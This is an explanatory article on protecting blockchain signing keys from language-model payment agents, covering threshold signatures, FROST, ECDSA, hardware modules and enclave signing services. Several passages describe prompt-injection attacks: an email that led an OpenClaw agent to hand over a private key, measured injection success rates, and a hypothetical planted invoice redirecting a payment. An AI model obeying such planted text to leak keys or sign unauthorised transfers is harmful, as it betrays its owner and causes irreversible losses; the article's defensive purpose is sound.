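# Keeping signing keys away from automated agents that request signatures

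## Signatures, requesters and signers

A digital signature is a short piece of data that a computer calculates from a message and a secret number, called the signing key. Anyone can check the signature, and the check succeeds only if someone used that key to sign exactly that message. Software companies sign their programs so that a customer's computer can recognise a genuine update. On a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement, a signature authorises a transfer of money.

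Programs that pay or trade for a person or a company therefore need signatures. Many newer ones are agents built on large language models. They take instructions in ordinary language, read emails and web pages, and act without a human confirming each step. Giving such an agent the signing key is simple but dangerous, because whoever holds the key can spend everything it controls. Engineers have designed several ways to let the agent request signatures without holding the key, either by splitting the key among several machines or by locking it in a service or device that returns only signatures. In these designs, the *owner* is the person or organisation whose money or identity the key controls. The *requester*, here usually the agent, asks for a signature on a message. The *signer* holds the key, or a piece of it, and decides whether to use it.

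### What a signature proves and what it moves

A signature scheme has three procedures. Key generation produces a signing key *sk* and a public key *pk*, which the owner can publish because nobody can feasibly compute *sk* from it. Signing takes the signing key and a message *m* and returns a signature, σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Verification takes the public key, the message and the signature and returns Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which is either "accept" or "reject". If even one digit of the message changes, verification rejects the old signature.

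In the simplest kind of blockchain account, the address corresponds to a public key. A transfer is a message that gives the payee, the asset, the amount and a running number that prevents the message from being used twice. The computers that maintain the ledger verify the signature, check that the balance is sufficient and record the transfer. They do not check anything else, such as whether the payee is familiar or the amount is unusual, so they also accept a transfer that a thief has signed with the owner's key.

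A bank can undo a mistaken card payment because it keeps the ledger and can write a correcting entry. A public blockchain has no such operator. Algithami (2026) explains in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of 317 works, that nobody can roll back a finalised transfer without violating the assumptions on which the computers reach agreement, so an erroneous or malicious payment becomes a permanent loss. Outside the ledger's rules, an honest recipient can return the money, and a token's issuer can sometimes freeze it at the receiving address, but both remedies depend on someone else's goodwill and speed.

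Algithami also contrasts signing keys with the credentials programs use for ordinary web services. A credential for a weather service has a limited scope, and the provider can cancel it. A blockchain signing key is more like a banknote, because possessing it is enough to have authority. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, makes a similar distinction for finance in general between a trading signal, which can be wrong without moving any assets, and a wallet signature, which changes rights and obligations. On this view, the program's sophistication hardly matters. A simple script with authority over a wallet may count as a financial agent, while a highly autonomous customer-service bot that cannot create obligations does not.

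### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a small furniture maker keeps $200,000 in a stablecoin, a blockchain token whose issuer promises to redeem each unit for a dollar. Suppliers email their invoices. An agent reads the inbox, compares each invoice with the orders on file and pays those that are due. On Monday it finds an invoice for $4,200 from the company's timber merchant.

Paying the merchant takes four steps. Someone proposes the payment by filling in the address, token and amount. Someone approves it by deciding that the company owes this sum and wants to pay it now. Someone signs it by applying the key to the exact message, and someone submits the signed message to the network. Finance departments have long given these steps to different people so that one careless or dishonest clerk cannot empty the account, but a single key holder can do all four. If the furniture maker's agent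 keeps the key in a file on its own computer, only the agent's judgement prevents a misread email from emptying the account.

Submitting a transaction is the easiest power to delegate. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of agents in commerce, describes a payment standard from the company OKX in which a broker checks the buyer's credentials and submits the settlement transaction. A party that only submits can delay or drop a payment but cannot redirect it, because changing the payee invalidates the signature.

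Approval is harder to assign. Mao and colleagues sort financial agents into four levels of autonomy, based largely on how much humans still approve. At level 0, the agent recommends actions and people carry them out. At level 1, it executes types of transaction that people approved beforehand, within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions. At level 2, it acts across a broad range within set rules, and people review its work periodically. At level 3, nobody reviews individual transactions. The furniture maker's agent would be at level 2 or 3, since the company bought it so that people could stop checking every invoice.

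The same review gives OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread widely in January 2026, as an example of a design in which the model either controls private keys directly or has delegated signing authority. If a separate signer computes a signature for whatever the agent sends, the agent still decides what gets signed, just as it would if it held the keys.

A human who approves every payment may still not be approving what the key signs. Schneier on Security's *Risks of PKI* considers a user who must confirm each signature with a fingerprint reader. Malicious code on her computer can wait until she confirms and then sign its own message instead of hers.

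### Losing the key

An agent that reads email is exposed to prompt injection, in which someone plants text that makes the agent act against its owner's instructions. This works because a language model receives the owner's instructions and the email as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between instructions to obey and content to read. *Don’t get pinched*, a review of OpenClaw by the security company Kaspersky, calls the problem inherent in language models and says that no foolproof defence exists. OpenClaw's own security page lists hijacking through emails, web addresses and documents among the documented attack patterns for all agent systems.

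Injection success rates vary a good deal. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) gave agents signing tools and had them read material containing planted instructions. Without the paper's proposed defences, the attack succeeded in 18.1% of 144 trials, with rates from 14.6% to 22.9% across three models. The test prompt included an instruction to follow all instructions from users and tools without refusing, so a model in ordinary use may well resist more often. A fourth model complied only once in 48 runs. However, the attack's success rate against one of the three models was 21.7% in an earlier run through a different provider and 14.6% in the later one. The resistance an owner relies on can therefore change without notice.

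In early 2026, Matvey Kukuy, chief executive of the software company Archestra.AI, used an injection to get a key from an OpenClaw agent. He sent an email with planted instructions to an inbox connected to the OpenClaw installation, then asked the agent to check the mail. Kaspersky reports that the agent handed over a private key from the computer. VentureBeat reports that this took five minutes and that the key was an SSH key, which gives access to other computers, not to a wallet. Sambrook and Sovio seem to mean the same episode when they write that a production framework lost its private keys. The two press accounts, however, describe a researcher's demonstration, and neither mentions stolen money.

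The mechanism would work the same way on a payment key. OpenClaw needed broad access to the operating system to be useful, so it could reach a key in an ordinary file. Anyone who could get text in front of the agent could then reach anything the agent could. Thieves also used malicious add-ons, and Kaspersky counts more than 230 published for OpenClaw between 27 January and 1 February 2026. The add-ons posed as trading bots and similar helpers, and installed software that collected, among other things, browser wallets and seed phrases, the lists of words from which a wallet can regenerate its keys.

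If the furniture maker lost its key in this way, the attacker would no longer need the agent. He could sign on his own computer at any time, for any amount up to the full $200,000. Switching off the agent would not stop him, and the company's logs would not record his signatures. The company's only remedy would be to move the money to an account with a new key before he took it.

### Misusing a key that nobody stole

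In 2012 attackers obtained valid signatures for malicious programs from the software company Adobe without, by Adobe's account, ever having the key. Adobe kept its code-signing keys in hardware security modules, devices that create and use keys internally and never release them. The servers that built Adobe's products sent requests to a signing service, which used the modules to sign. According to Adobe's statement, quoted at length in Esler (2012), *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th*, the attackers first compromised another Adobe machine and from there reached one of the build servers. They then asked the service to sign their programs "via the standard protocol used for valid Adobe software".

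The compromised server's account could access the source code of only one product, and in the signing infrastructure it could only request signatures. That permission was enough to get malware signed. Adobe's *Security Advisory* (2012) lists two malicious utilities with signature times of 25 and 26 July 2012. One was pwdump7, which extracts password hashes (scrambled forms of passwords) from Windows and came as two separately signed files. The other was myGeeksmail.dll, a malicious filter for web servers.

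Adobe stated that the private key "was not extracted from the HSM". It made this claim while the forensic work was still under way, and it had the most to lose from the opposite finding. Esler said he trusted Adobe's security chief and had no reason to doubt the team, but added that the full extent of the damage was unknown. The rest of the account fits the claim. Adobe had forensic evidence linking the build server to the signing of the malicious files, and an attacker with a copy of the key would have had no reason to send requests through that server.

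The misuse was hard to repair because verifying a signature does not show whether the request behind it was honest. Adobe therefore had to go by date, and on 4 October it revoked the certificate, which ties a company's name to its public key, for everything signed after 10 July. This affected genuine products too, so Adobe issued updates for them with a new certificate. The Next Web's *Adobe finds a code-signing server has been hacked* (2012) reports that Adobe meanwhile set up an interim signing service in which people checked offline that each file was valid Adobe software. The build server could still propose files for signing, but it could no longer approve them, in the terms of the invoice example.

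A payment cannot be repaired that way. The revocation came about ten weeks after the malicious signatures. A stablecoin transfer is normally final long before that, and revoking the key afterwards does not recover the funds.

Suppose the furniture maker's agent receives an email in the timber merchant's name saying that the merchant's payment address has changed. Planted text in the email tells the agent to treat the change as already verified, so the agent requests a signature on a transfer of $4,200 to the new address. Wherever the key is kept, the signer receives a well-formed request from a known requester and signs it. The attacker gets this payment but not the key, so he must mislead the agent again to get another. Each attempt passes through the signer, which could refuse it, count it or hold it for a person to review. This chance to refuse is the practical benefit of keeping the key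 out of the agent's reach, and it is lost if the signer never refuses a request.

### What unforgeability covers

Cryptographers have a standard test for whether a signature scheme is secure, and it goes back to Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*. The name of the property is existential unforgeability under adaptive chosen-message attack. Its definition takes the form of a game between an attacker and a party that holds the key:

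1. The key holder generates a pair (*sk*, *pk*) and gives the attacker *pk*.
2. The attacker names any message *m*₁ and receives a valid signature on it. Having seen the result, he names *m*₂, and so on for as many messages as he has time for. Call the set of all these messages *Q*.
3. The attacker outputs a message *m*\* and a signature σ\*. He wins if Verify(*pk*, *m*\*, σ\*) accepts and *m*\* is not in *Q*.

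The scheme is unforgeable if every attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible probability of winning. "Existential" means that the attacker can win with any new message, even a meaningless one. "Adaptive" means that the attacker may choose each request based on earlier answers.

Some plausible schemes fail under these terms, which are generous to the attacker. In the textbook version of RSA, an early public-key system, the signature on *m* is *m*^*d* mod *n*, where *d* is the secret. An attacker who requests signatures on *m*₁ and *m*₂ can multiply them to get a valid signature on *m*₁ × *m*₂, a message he never asked about. Goldwasser and colleagues built a scheme, based on the difficulty of factoring large integers, in which an attacker can't forge even one extra signature, however many he requests. Other researchers soon used the definition to judge their own schemes.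 In *How To Sign Given Any Trapdoor Function*, Bellare and Micali presented a scheme with a different mathematical basis, claimed security in the same sense, and noted that only one earlier scheme had reached that level.

Neither the OpenClaw case nor the Adobe case involved a win in this game. The game assumes that the attacker never holds *sk*, so the theorem does not apply once a key is stolen. The attacker may request signatures on malicious messages. In the Adobe case, the attackers requested signatures on the three malicious files that Adobe listed, so all three are in *Q* and none is a forgery. The $4,200 transfer to the false timber merchant is also in *Q*.

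The definition treats every answered request as legitimate. It has no condition on who asked, what the owner wanted or whether the key holder should have answered. Neither does the stricter version, which also counts a new signature on an old message as a forgery. The omission is reasonable, because whether the furniture maker owes $4,200 to a given address depends on its orders and suppliers, not on any property of the number *m*.

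Unforgeability still limits the damage. If a signer using an unforgeable scheme answers a million hostile requests, the attacker gets a million signatures, but neither the key nor a signature on any other message. As long as the key stays with the signer, the harm cannot exceed what the signed messages permit. The proof does not cover how a message gets into *Q*, which depends heavily on the requester. Sambrook and Sovio observe that putting the key in hardware moves the attack from reading the key to convincing the agent to invoke it. This makes the agent what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program with authority that someone without authority has misled. Even if the furniture maker installed the best signature scheme and hardware available, the false invoice would go through unless somebody compared the request with what the company had agreed to pay.

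## How a key is split and still signs

A key kept away from the agent still has to be stored somewhere. If one machine holds the whole key, a thief only has to break into that machine, and the owner loses access to the money if it breaks down. Splitting the key among several machines helps with both problems, provided they can still sign together.

### Splitting a secret

A single well-guarded copy of a key can be lost in one accident, but each extra copy gives thieves another chance to steal it. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) addresses this problem by splitting a secret into *n* pieces so that any *t* of them recover it and *t* − 1 reveal nothing about it. Cryptographers call this rule a *t*-of-*n* threshold, and each piece of a signing key is called a key share.

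With a threshold of two, the method works because two points determine a straight line but one point does not. In this example, the signing key is 5 and all arithmetic is modulo 17, which keeps only the remainder after division by 17, so 20 becomes 3. Division works too, and dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 9 because 2 · 9 = 18, which becomes 1.

A dealer who knows the key picks a random slope between 0 and 16, say 3, and draws the line 5 + 3x. The key is the line's height at x = 0. The shares are the heights at 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two holders can work back to the height at 0 by weighting their shares:

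- Holders 1 and 2 compute 2 · 8 − 1 · 11 = 5.
- Holders 2 and 3 compute 3 · 11 − 2 · 14 = 5.
- Holders 1 and 3 compute 10 · 8 + 8 · 14 = 192, which leaves 5.

The weights are called Lagrange coefficients, written λ. When holder *i* works with holder *j*, holder *i*'s weight is *j*/(*j* − *i*). The weight depends only on who takes part, so it can be public. For a higher threshold *t*, the dealer replaces the line with a curve, a polynomial of degree *t* − 1, and each weight becomes a product of such fractions.

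On his own, holder 1 knows only that the line passes through 8 at x = 1. If the key were 0, the slope would be 8. If the key were 1, the slope would be 7. Each of the 17 possible keys fits exactly one slope. Since the dealer chose the slope at random, every key is equally likely, and holder 1 learns nothing about the key from his share. If the scheme used ordinary whole numbers and a positive slope instead of remainders, he would know from a share of 8 that the key is less than 8.

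A 2-of-3 key survives the destruction of one share and the theft of another. The owner can still sign with the two remaining shares, and the thief has only one.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

Shamir imagined a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share of the signing key. A signing device accepts any three cards, generates a temporary copy of the key, signs the cheque and destroys the copy. Shamir noted that the device needs no protection against inspection, because it stores no secret.

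That is true between signatures, but during a signature the device has the whole key in memory, where malicious code can copy it. A company whose agent pays twenty invoices a day would rebuild the key on that device twenty times a day, and a thief would need to copy it only once. NIST (2019), the US standards agency, therefore describes secret sharing as protection for data at rest. To sign without recombining the key, the holders need a threshold signature scheme.

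Such a scheme is easiest to build when the signing formula is linear, meaning it only adds secrets together or multiplies them by public numbers. Schnorr signatures have this property. They use a group, a set of elements that computers can add, with a fixed public element G. Anyone can quickly compute *a*G, which is G added to itself *a* times, but nobody knows a feasible way to get *a* back from *a*G. Adding two of these results gives *a*G + *b*G = (*a* + *b*)G. Below, x is the signing key and xG is the public key.

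To sign, the key holder picks a fresh random secret *k*, called a nonce, and computes R = *k*G. He then puts R, the public key and the message through a hash function, which scrambles them into an unpredictable number *e*. The signature consists of R and

s = k + e·x

The verifier checks that sG = R + e·(xG). The nonce hides the key, because the equation contains two unknowns, *k* and x.

Now let holders 1 and 2 sign with their shares of 8 and 11. They choose nonce shares of 3 and 6, so the joint nonce is 9. Suppose the hash gives *e* = 4. Each holder multiplies the share by *e* and by the public weight, then adds the nonce share:

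- Holder 1 computes 3 + 4 · 2 · 8 = 67, which leaves 16.
- Holder 2 computes 6 + 4 · (−1) · 11 = −38, which leaves 13.

These contributions, called partial signatures, sum to 29, which leaves 12 after division by 17. Someone with the whole key would compute 9 + 4 · 5 = 29 and also get 12. Neither holder has seen the other's share, the joint nonce or the key.

This toy example is insecure because anyone can try all 17 keys by hand. Ed25519, a widely used scheme of the Schnorr type, has a modulus slightly more than 2^252. A practical protocol must also cope with holders who cheat and with an attacker who runs many signing sessions at once.

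### The two rounds of FROST

FROST is a protocol for doing this arithmetic over a network. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies it in detail, but is an informational document, not an internet standard. Besides the signers, the protocol has a coordinator, which chooses who signs, forwards messages and adds up the results. The coordinator needs no secret, so the furniture maker's agent could do this job.

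In round one, each chosen signer *i* draws two random nonces, *d*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ. It keeps them and sends the coordinator their public counterparts, Dᵢ = *d*ᵢG and Bᵢ = *b*ᵢG, which are called commitments. Round two has five steps:

1. The coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list of commitments.
2. Each signer checks that its own commitments are on the list, and applies whatever rules it has about which messages it may sign.
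3. Each signer hashes the public key, the message, the list and its own number into a binding factor ρᵢ, which ties its nonces to this one request. It computes the joint R by adding up Dᵢ + ρᵢBᵢ for all signers, and then computes *e* as in an ordinary Schnorr signature.
4. Each signer returns the partial signature *z*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ + ρᵢ*b*ᵢ + λᵢ·*e*·xᵢ, where xᵢ is its key share, and deletes both nonces.
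5. The coordinator adds the partial signatures to get *s*, checks the result against the public key and publishes (R, *s*).

Formal papers on these schemes use slightly different terms. For example, *From TS-SUF-2 to TS-SUF-4* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calls the coordinator the leader and the package it sends the leader request. This request specifies the message, the chosen signers and the values they prepared in advance.

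A verifier cannot tell the resulting signature from one made by a single signer. Connolly and colleagues include settings under which ordinary Ed25519 software accepts the signature, so a blockchain that uses Ed25519 needs no changes.

Every signer chosen for a session has to cooperate. One malformed partial signature makes the combined signature invalid. The coordinator can then test each partial signature by checking that *z*ᵢG equals Dᵢ + ρᵢBᵢ + λᵢ·*e*·(xᵢG), and exclude the signer whose contribution fails from the next attempt. If a signer doesn't answer, the protocol can't detect it, so the surrounding software has to. With a 2-of-3 key, the coordinator can try again with the third holder.

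Holders must delete their nonces because reusing one can reveal a secret share. Suppose holder 1 in the toy example used nonce share 3 again, in a session where *e* is 7. Its second partial signature would be 3 + 7 · 2 · 8 = 115, which is 13 modulo 17. Anyone who subtracts this from the first partial signature, 16, gets 3 = (4 − 7) · 2 · share. The only solution modulo 17 is 8, which is the secret share.

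Ordinary Ed25519 avoids accidental nonce reuse by calculating the nonce from the key and the message, so the same message always gets the same nonce. With several signers, this method can expose an honest signer's share of the key. A dishonest participant can request two signatures on the same message and change its own commitment in between, which changes *e* while the honest signer's nonce stays the same. FROST signers therefore mix 32 bytes of fresh randomness into every nonce.

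### Why ECDSA is harder

The owner cannot always choose Schnorr, because the blockchain determines which signatures it accepts. Ordinary Ethereum accounts, for instance, use a different formula called ECDSA, which Adjedj, Blokh and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Round 2PC ECDSA at the Cost of 1 OLE*, call by far the most widely deployed signature scheme. It also starts with a secret nonce *k* and R = *k*G. With *h* as the hash of the message and *r* as a number taken from the coordinates of R, the signature is *r* together with

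s = k⁻¹ · (h + r·x)

Here *k*⁻¹ is the inverse of the nonce, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *k*. The holders' pieces of the nonce add up to *k*, but the inverses of those pieces do not add up to *k*⁻¹. In the toy example, the joint nonce was 3 + 6 = 9, and its inverse modulo 17 is 2. The inverse of 3 is 6 and the inverse of 6 is 3, so adding them gives 9 instead of 2.

The formula also contains *k*⁻¹·x, a product of two secrets. Suppose holder 1 has the pieces *u*₁ of *k*⁻¹ and x₁ of the key, and holder 2 has *u*₂ and x₂. Multiplying (*u*₁ + *u*₂) by (x₁ + x₂) gives four terms. Holder 1 can compute *u*₁x₁ alone and holder 2 can compute *u*₂x₂ alone, but *u*₁x₂ and *u*₂x₁ each need one number from each holder.

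Oblivious linear evaluation solves the problem of mixed terms. Suppose holder 1 has 3, holder 2 has 8, and they want two numbers that add up to the product, 24, which is 7 modulo 17. Holder 2 encrypts 8 with a scheme that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers and sends the result to holder 1. Without decrypting it, holder 1 multiplies it by 3, adds a random mask of 4 and sends it back. Holder 2 decrypts it and gets 28, which is 11 modulo 17. Holder 1 keeps −4, which is 13 modulo 17. The two results, 11 and 13, add up to 24, and neither holder has learned the other's input.

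Once the holders can multiply shared secrets, they can also invert the nonce. They jointly generate a second random secret, say 4, of which each knows only a piece, and reveal its product with the nonce. In the example, 9 · 4 = 36 leaves 2, which reveals nothing about the nonce because the other factor is random. The holders can invert 2 openly, which also gives 9. Each holder then multiplies its piece of the 4 by this 9. The new pieces add up to 36, which leaves 2, the inverse of the nonce.

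A holder can cheat in these steps by submitting numbers outside the permitted range. These can make the encrypted arithmetic overflow, and the holder can use the result to attack the other side's secrets. Many ECDSA protocols therefore require zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a hidden number is in range without revealing it. These proofs account for much of the protocols' overhead.

Two-party protocols suit a wallet company whose server shares a different key with each customer. Adjedj and colleagues, most of whom work at one such company, Fireblocks, describe a protocol that needs only one message in each direction. In their tests, a signature took about 50 milliseconds of computation and 2 kilobytes of traffic. The only other protocol they found with so few messages took 28 milliseconds but sent 135 kilobytes. An older one took 12 milliseconds and 0.9 kilobytes, but it needed four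 rounds, and its security can fail when sessions overlap. On a slow connection, the number of rounds probably matters more than computation time. In any two-party design, every signature needs both shares, so losing either one locks the account unless somebody has a backup.

Multi-party protocols allow a general *t*-of-*n* threshold, so the owner can lose a share and still sign. They also require more interaction. A product of two shared secrets has *t*(*t* − 1) mixed terms among *t* signers, which is 2 for two signers and 20 for five, and each term needs an exchange between a pair of machines.

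Official standards for these schemes are still some way off. NIST published its final terms in January in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) and is still in the preview phase, with 24 talks scheduled between 30 September and 13 October 2026. An owner who buys threshold signing today therefore has to rely on published papers and the vendor's code.

### Presignatures

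Most of the work in ECDSA does not involve the message, so the signers can prepare the nonce, its inverse and the product *k*⁻¹·x before they know the message. Signature material computed in advance this way is called a presignature. Groth and Shoup (2022), in *On the security of ECDSA with additive key derivation and presignatures*, note that presignatures make the remaining online phase extremely efficient.

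The saving is easy to see in the toy numbers. The inverse of the nonce is 2 and the key is 5, so their product is 10. Suppose the holders have spent the night preparing random pieces of both. Holder 1 has 7 and 3, and holder 2 has 12 and 7. The first numbers sum to 19, which leaves 2, and the second numbers sum to 10. In the morning a message arrives with *h* = 6, and *r* is 4. Each holder multiplies its first number by *h* and its second by *r*:

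- Holder 1 computes 6 · 7 + 4 · 3 = 54, which leaves 3.
- Holder 2 computes 6 · 12 + 4 · 7 = 100, which leaves 15.

The total is 18, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17. The whole key gives the same answer, since 2 · (6 + 4 · 5) = 52 also leaves 1. The holders exchanged all the encrypted numbers overnight, and in the morning each sent a single number.

Preparing part of a signature before the message is known is attractive for an agent that must pay within a second or so. FROST allows something similar, because its first round does not need the message. But the signers must store the prepared values secretly and use each one only once. A machine restored from yesterday's backup may still have a presignature that it used this morning. Groth and Shoup showed that presignatures also open ECDSA to some forgery attacks that the plain scheme resists.

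### Creating and renewing the shares

In the toy example, a dealer knew the key before splitting it. Connolly and colleagues describe this arrangement for FROST and say the owner must trust the dealer to generate good randomness, keep the secret values confidential and delete them after handing out the shares. If an attacker compromises the dealer's machine while it is splitting the key, the threshold gives no protection, because the attacker can copy the whole key and sign without the shareholders.

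A careless or malicious dealer can also hand out shares that do not lie on one line. The holders would discover only later that some combinations of them cannot sign. Verifiable secret sharing lets them check their shares as soon as they receive them. The dealer of the line 5 + 3x publishes 5G and 3G, which reveal neither number. Holder 2, who received 11, computes 11G and compares it with 5G + 2 · 3G. A share of 12 would fail this test. All the holders must also confirm that they received the same published values, since the dealer could otherwise show each of them a different line.

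Distributed key generation needs no dealer. Each holder deals shares of a random secret, and the key is the sum of these secrets, which nobody computes. Suppose the three holders choose the lines 6 + 10x, 1 + 4x and 15 + 6x, working modulo 17. Each holder sends the other two their points on its line. Holder 1 ends up with 16, 5 and 4, which sum to 25, or 8 modulo 17. Holders 2 and 3 get 11 and 14 in the same way. These are the same shares as before, because the three lines add up to 5 + 3x. Each holder also publishes its secret multiplied by G, and the public key is the sum of these values, 6G + 1G + 15G.

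The holders check one another's lines with the same test as above. In some configurations, a participant who publishes last can still pick a starting value that cancels out the others' and gives that participant control of the joint key. PedPoP, a key generation protocol for FROST, prevents this by making each participant prove that it knows the secret behind the value it publishes.

A thief might also break into one machine in March and another in September, which would give him enough shares to recover a 2-of-3 key. Shamir's remedy was to draw a new line through the same key and replace all the shares. Without a dealer, the holders can do this by each contributing a random part of a line that is 0 at x = 0 and adding that line to the old one. If the added line is 6x, 5 + 3x becomes 5 + 9x, and the shares 8, 11 and 14 become 14, 6 and 15. If the thief then combines his 8 from March with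 holder 2's new 6, he gets 2 · 8 − 6 = 10 instead of the key, 5. The key has not changed, so the public key and the account's address stay the same.

Refreshing limits the damage from thefts of fewer than *t* shares between one refresh and the next. A thief who gets *t* shares from the same period can compute the key, which stays valid after a refresh. Holders must also erase their old shares, because *t* old shares from the same period can still recover the key if they survive in a backup.

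Groth and Shoup mention that a refresh can also change who holds shares. Shamir had pointed out that when an executive leaves a company, his share is gone only if he makes it inaccessible even to himself. After a refresh, his old share is useless unless he finds enough other people who kept theirs.

### Multisignature accounts

Before threshold schemes became practical, blockchains offered a simpler way to require several approvals. In a multisignature account, each signer has a complete key. The account's rules list the public keys and the number of signatures needed, and the computers that maintain the ledger check each signature separately. Nobody has to split a key, so the signers need no joint protocol and can use ordinary signing software on ordinary devices.

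A multisignature account and a threshold key can both require two signers out of three, and a stolen key in the first counts as one approval, as does a stolen share in the second. For a multisignature account, the ledger's rules or the code of a contract on the ledger enforce the requirement. For a threshold key, the ledger doesn't enforce it, because it receives a single signature with no indication that there was a threshold.

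Anyone can see which keys approved a multisignature payment. This helps an owner find out which machine signed a false invoice, but it also shows thieves how many devices they need to attack. A threshold signature hides who signed and how many signers were required, so the owner must rely on logs kept by the signers or the coordinator to find out who took part. A threshold payment is also usually cheaper, because the ledger stores and checks one signature instead of several, and it works on any chain that accepts the signature scheme.

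Replacing a signer is more reliable with multisignatures than with a threshold key. The owner changes the list of keys on the ledger or moves the money to a new account, and the old key can no longer help authorize spending it. The holders of a threshold key can replace a member without changing the ledger, but they have to trust that enough of the old shares no longer exist.

### What fewer than t shares can do

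A threshold scheme guarantees that anyone with fewer than *t* shares cannot sign. For FROST, Connolly and colleagues say this holds if the shares were generated and distributed securely and if computing *a* from *a*G is infeasible, which a large quantum computer would change. The attacker may control the coordinator and up to *t* − 1 of the share holders, and may read all the traffic, since the protocol does not require confidential messages. He still cannot produce a valid signature on a message unless at least one holder outside his control has issued a partial signature for it.

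A thief who has taken over the furniture maker's agent and stolen one share of its 2-of-3 key can delay or stop payments, but he cannot move any of the $200,000 unless one of the other two machines also signs.

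## Services that hold the key and sign on request

A machine that holds a signing key, or a share of one, has to decide which requests to sign. Several companies offer services that store the key and make this decision for its owner. The service checks who is asking and whether the owner's rules allow the request, and returns only the signature.

### One request from start to finish

A US company, Turnkey (2025), has published a detailed description of its service. The programs that handle keys run in enclaves, hardware-isolated parts of a processor whose memory the host machine cannot read. Suppose the furniture maker's agent uses this service to pay the timber merchant's genuine invoice for $4,200:

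1. The agent puts the unsigned transaction and the current time into a request and signs the whole request with an API key. This key identifies the agent to Turnkey. It cannot sign for the company's account on the ledger.
2. Turnkey's ordinary servers forward the request to the enclaves. They cannot alter it without invalidating the agent's signature.
3. An enclave called the parser reads the transaction and extracts details such as the payee and the amount.
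4. The policy engine looks up the agent's public key in the company's list of users, rejects any request more than an hour old and applies the company's rules. It then issues a signed ruling that contains the request and the decision.
5. The signer checks the ruling, decrypts the account's key, signs the transaction and discards the decrypted key.
6. The servers return the signature to the agent, which can verify it with the public key.
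7. The policy engine produces a signed record of its decision, which the company can keep in its log.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, published a sample of such a record in an article by one of its architects and Turnkey's chief technology officer. The record contains the decision and fingerprints of the data behind it, so an auditor also needs a copy of the original request to identify the approved payment.

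The enclaves cannot call one another, so the ordinary servers carry results between them. Each enclave signs what it produces and checks the signatures on what it receives, which stops a dishonest administrator from forging a decision. The administrator could still give the policy engine an old list of users that gives a dismissed employee access. Turnkey therefore has another enclave sign each customer's data and renew that signature regularly. The policy engine rejects data whose signature is too old, so an outdated list works only until its last signature expires.

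The signer can apply rules about the payee only if it receives the whole transaction, because a blockchain signature covers a hash and nobody can work out the payee from the hash alone. The Ethereum Foundation advises institutions that keep keys in enclaves to avoid interfaces that sign arbitrary bytes.

### A hardware module

Programs usually use a hardware security module through PKCS#11, a standard set of commands that works with devices from different makers. A program logs in with a PIN, selects a key and sends the data to sign. If the owner has marked the key as sensitive and non-extractable, the module should refuse to reveal it to any caller, even one with the PIN.

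The standard signing command has no field for a payee or a spending limit. For an ECDSA payment, the program typically computes the hash and sends only the hash to the module. Any payment rules must run in software in front of the module, and whoever controls that software can change them. An attacker who takes over a host that can log in to the module can get signatures on anything, as Adobe's attackers did, but cannot extract the key.

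Cloud companies rent out similar services. AWS's *API Sign* lists the permission a caller needs to get a signature from Amazon's key service. The owner grants this permission in a policy attached to the key. In a forum discussion, *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, one participant recommends such services for agents that already run in the cloud, because they are simpler and cheaper than a new design and never give the agent the key. That is a fair argument about preventing theft of the key, but it doesn't address misuse.

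A program cannot detect from the PKCS#11 commands whether special hardware is behind them. Zetrix's *Crypto architecture split* describes an agent wallet that signs payments through PKCS#11 with SoftHSM, a program that imitates a hardware module. SoftHSM keeps keys in ordinary storage, so an attacker who controls the host and learns the PIN can copy the keys.

Cubist, a company that sells signing infrastructure, argues that common remote signers, the separate programs that sign for validators, check far too little. Validators are the computers that maintain certain blockchains. According to Cubist, existing signers accept nearly every request, whatever the message and whichever key the caller names. The exception is a check against signing conflicting messages, for which a blockchain can fine the validator, and Cubist says that even this check assumes a trusted client. The signers' designers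 assumed an honest client, and running the same signer in an enclave does not change that assumption.

Cubist has an obvious commercial interest in this criticism and names only one tool, Web3Signer. The criticism also applies to a bare hardware module with a logged-in host. It does not apply to Turnkey's signer, which refuses to act without a decision from the policy engine, unless the owner writes a rule that allows every transaction.

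### An enclave

In 2026 Turnkey launched Agentic Payments, which gives each agent a wallet whose key stays in an enclave. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that agents request signatures with an API key and that the enclave applies the owner's rules before each signature. The owner can also require a person or a second agent to approve large payments.

Turnkey claims that nobody, including its own staff, can read the key. The database holds only an encrypted copy, and the enclaves need a master secret to decrypt it. An enclave has no permanent storage, so it starts without the secret. Several Turnkey operators each hold a share of the secret, and a minimum number of them must send their shares before the enclave can work.

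Before sending a share, each operator uses remote attestation to check the enclave's software. The operator builds the software from its source code and computes a fingerprint of the result. Amazon's hardware computes a fingerprint of the software that the enclave started and signs that fingerprint. If the two fingerprints match, the operator knows that nobody has substituted a different program.

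AWS says that no single Turnkey engineer can alter an enclave or rebuild the master secret. A large enough group of operators probably could, since they could also combine their shares of the secret outside an enclave. Turnkey counts these operators among the trusted parties in its threat model. Customers can also obtain the attestation, but a matching fingerprint shows only which software is running. As the Ethereum Foundation points out, a bug in the policy code can make an enclave sign requests it should refuse while its attestation still looks valid.

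To change a rule, a user sends a request that the policy engine has to approve like any other. But if enough members of a group of users called the root quorum approve an action, the service carries it out without checking the rules. A new customer starts with a root quorum of one, the first user. If a developer gives that user's API key to the agent, none of the company's rules restrict the agent. Turnkey recommends a quorum of several people as the customer grows.

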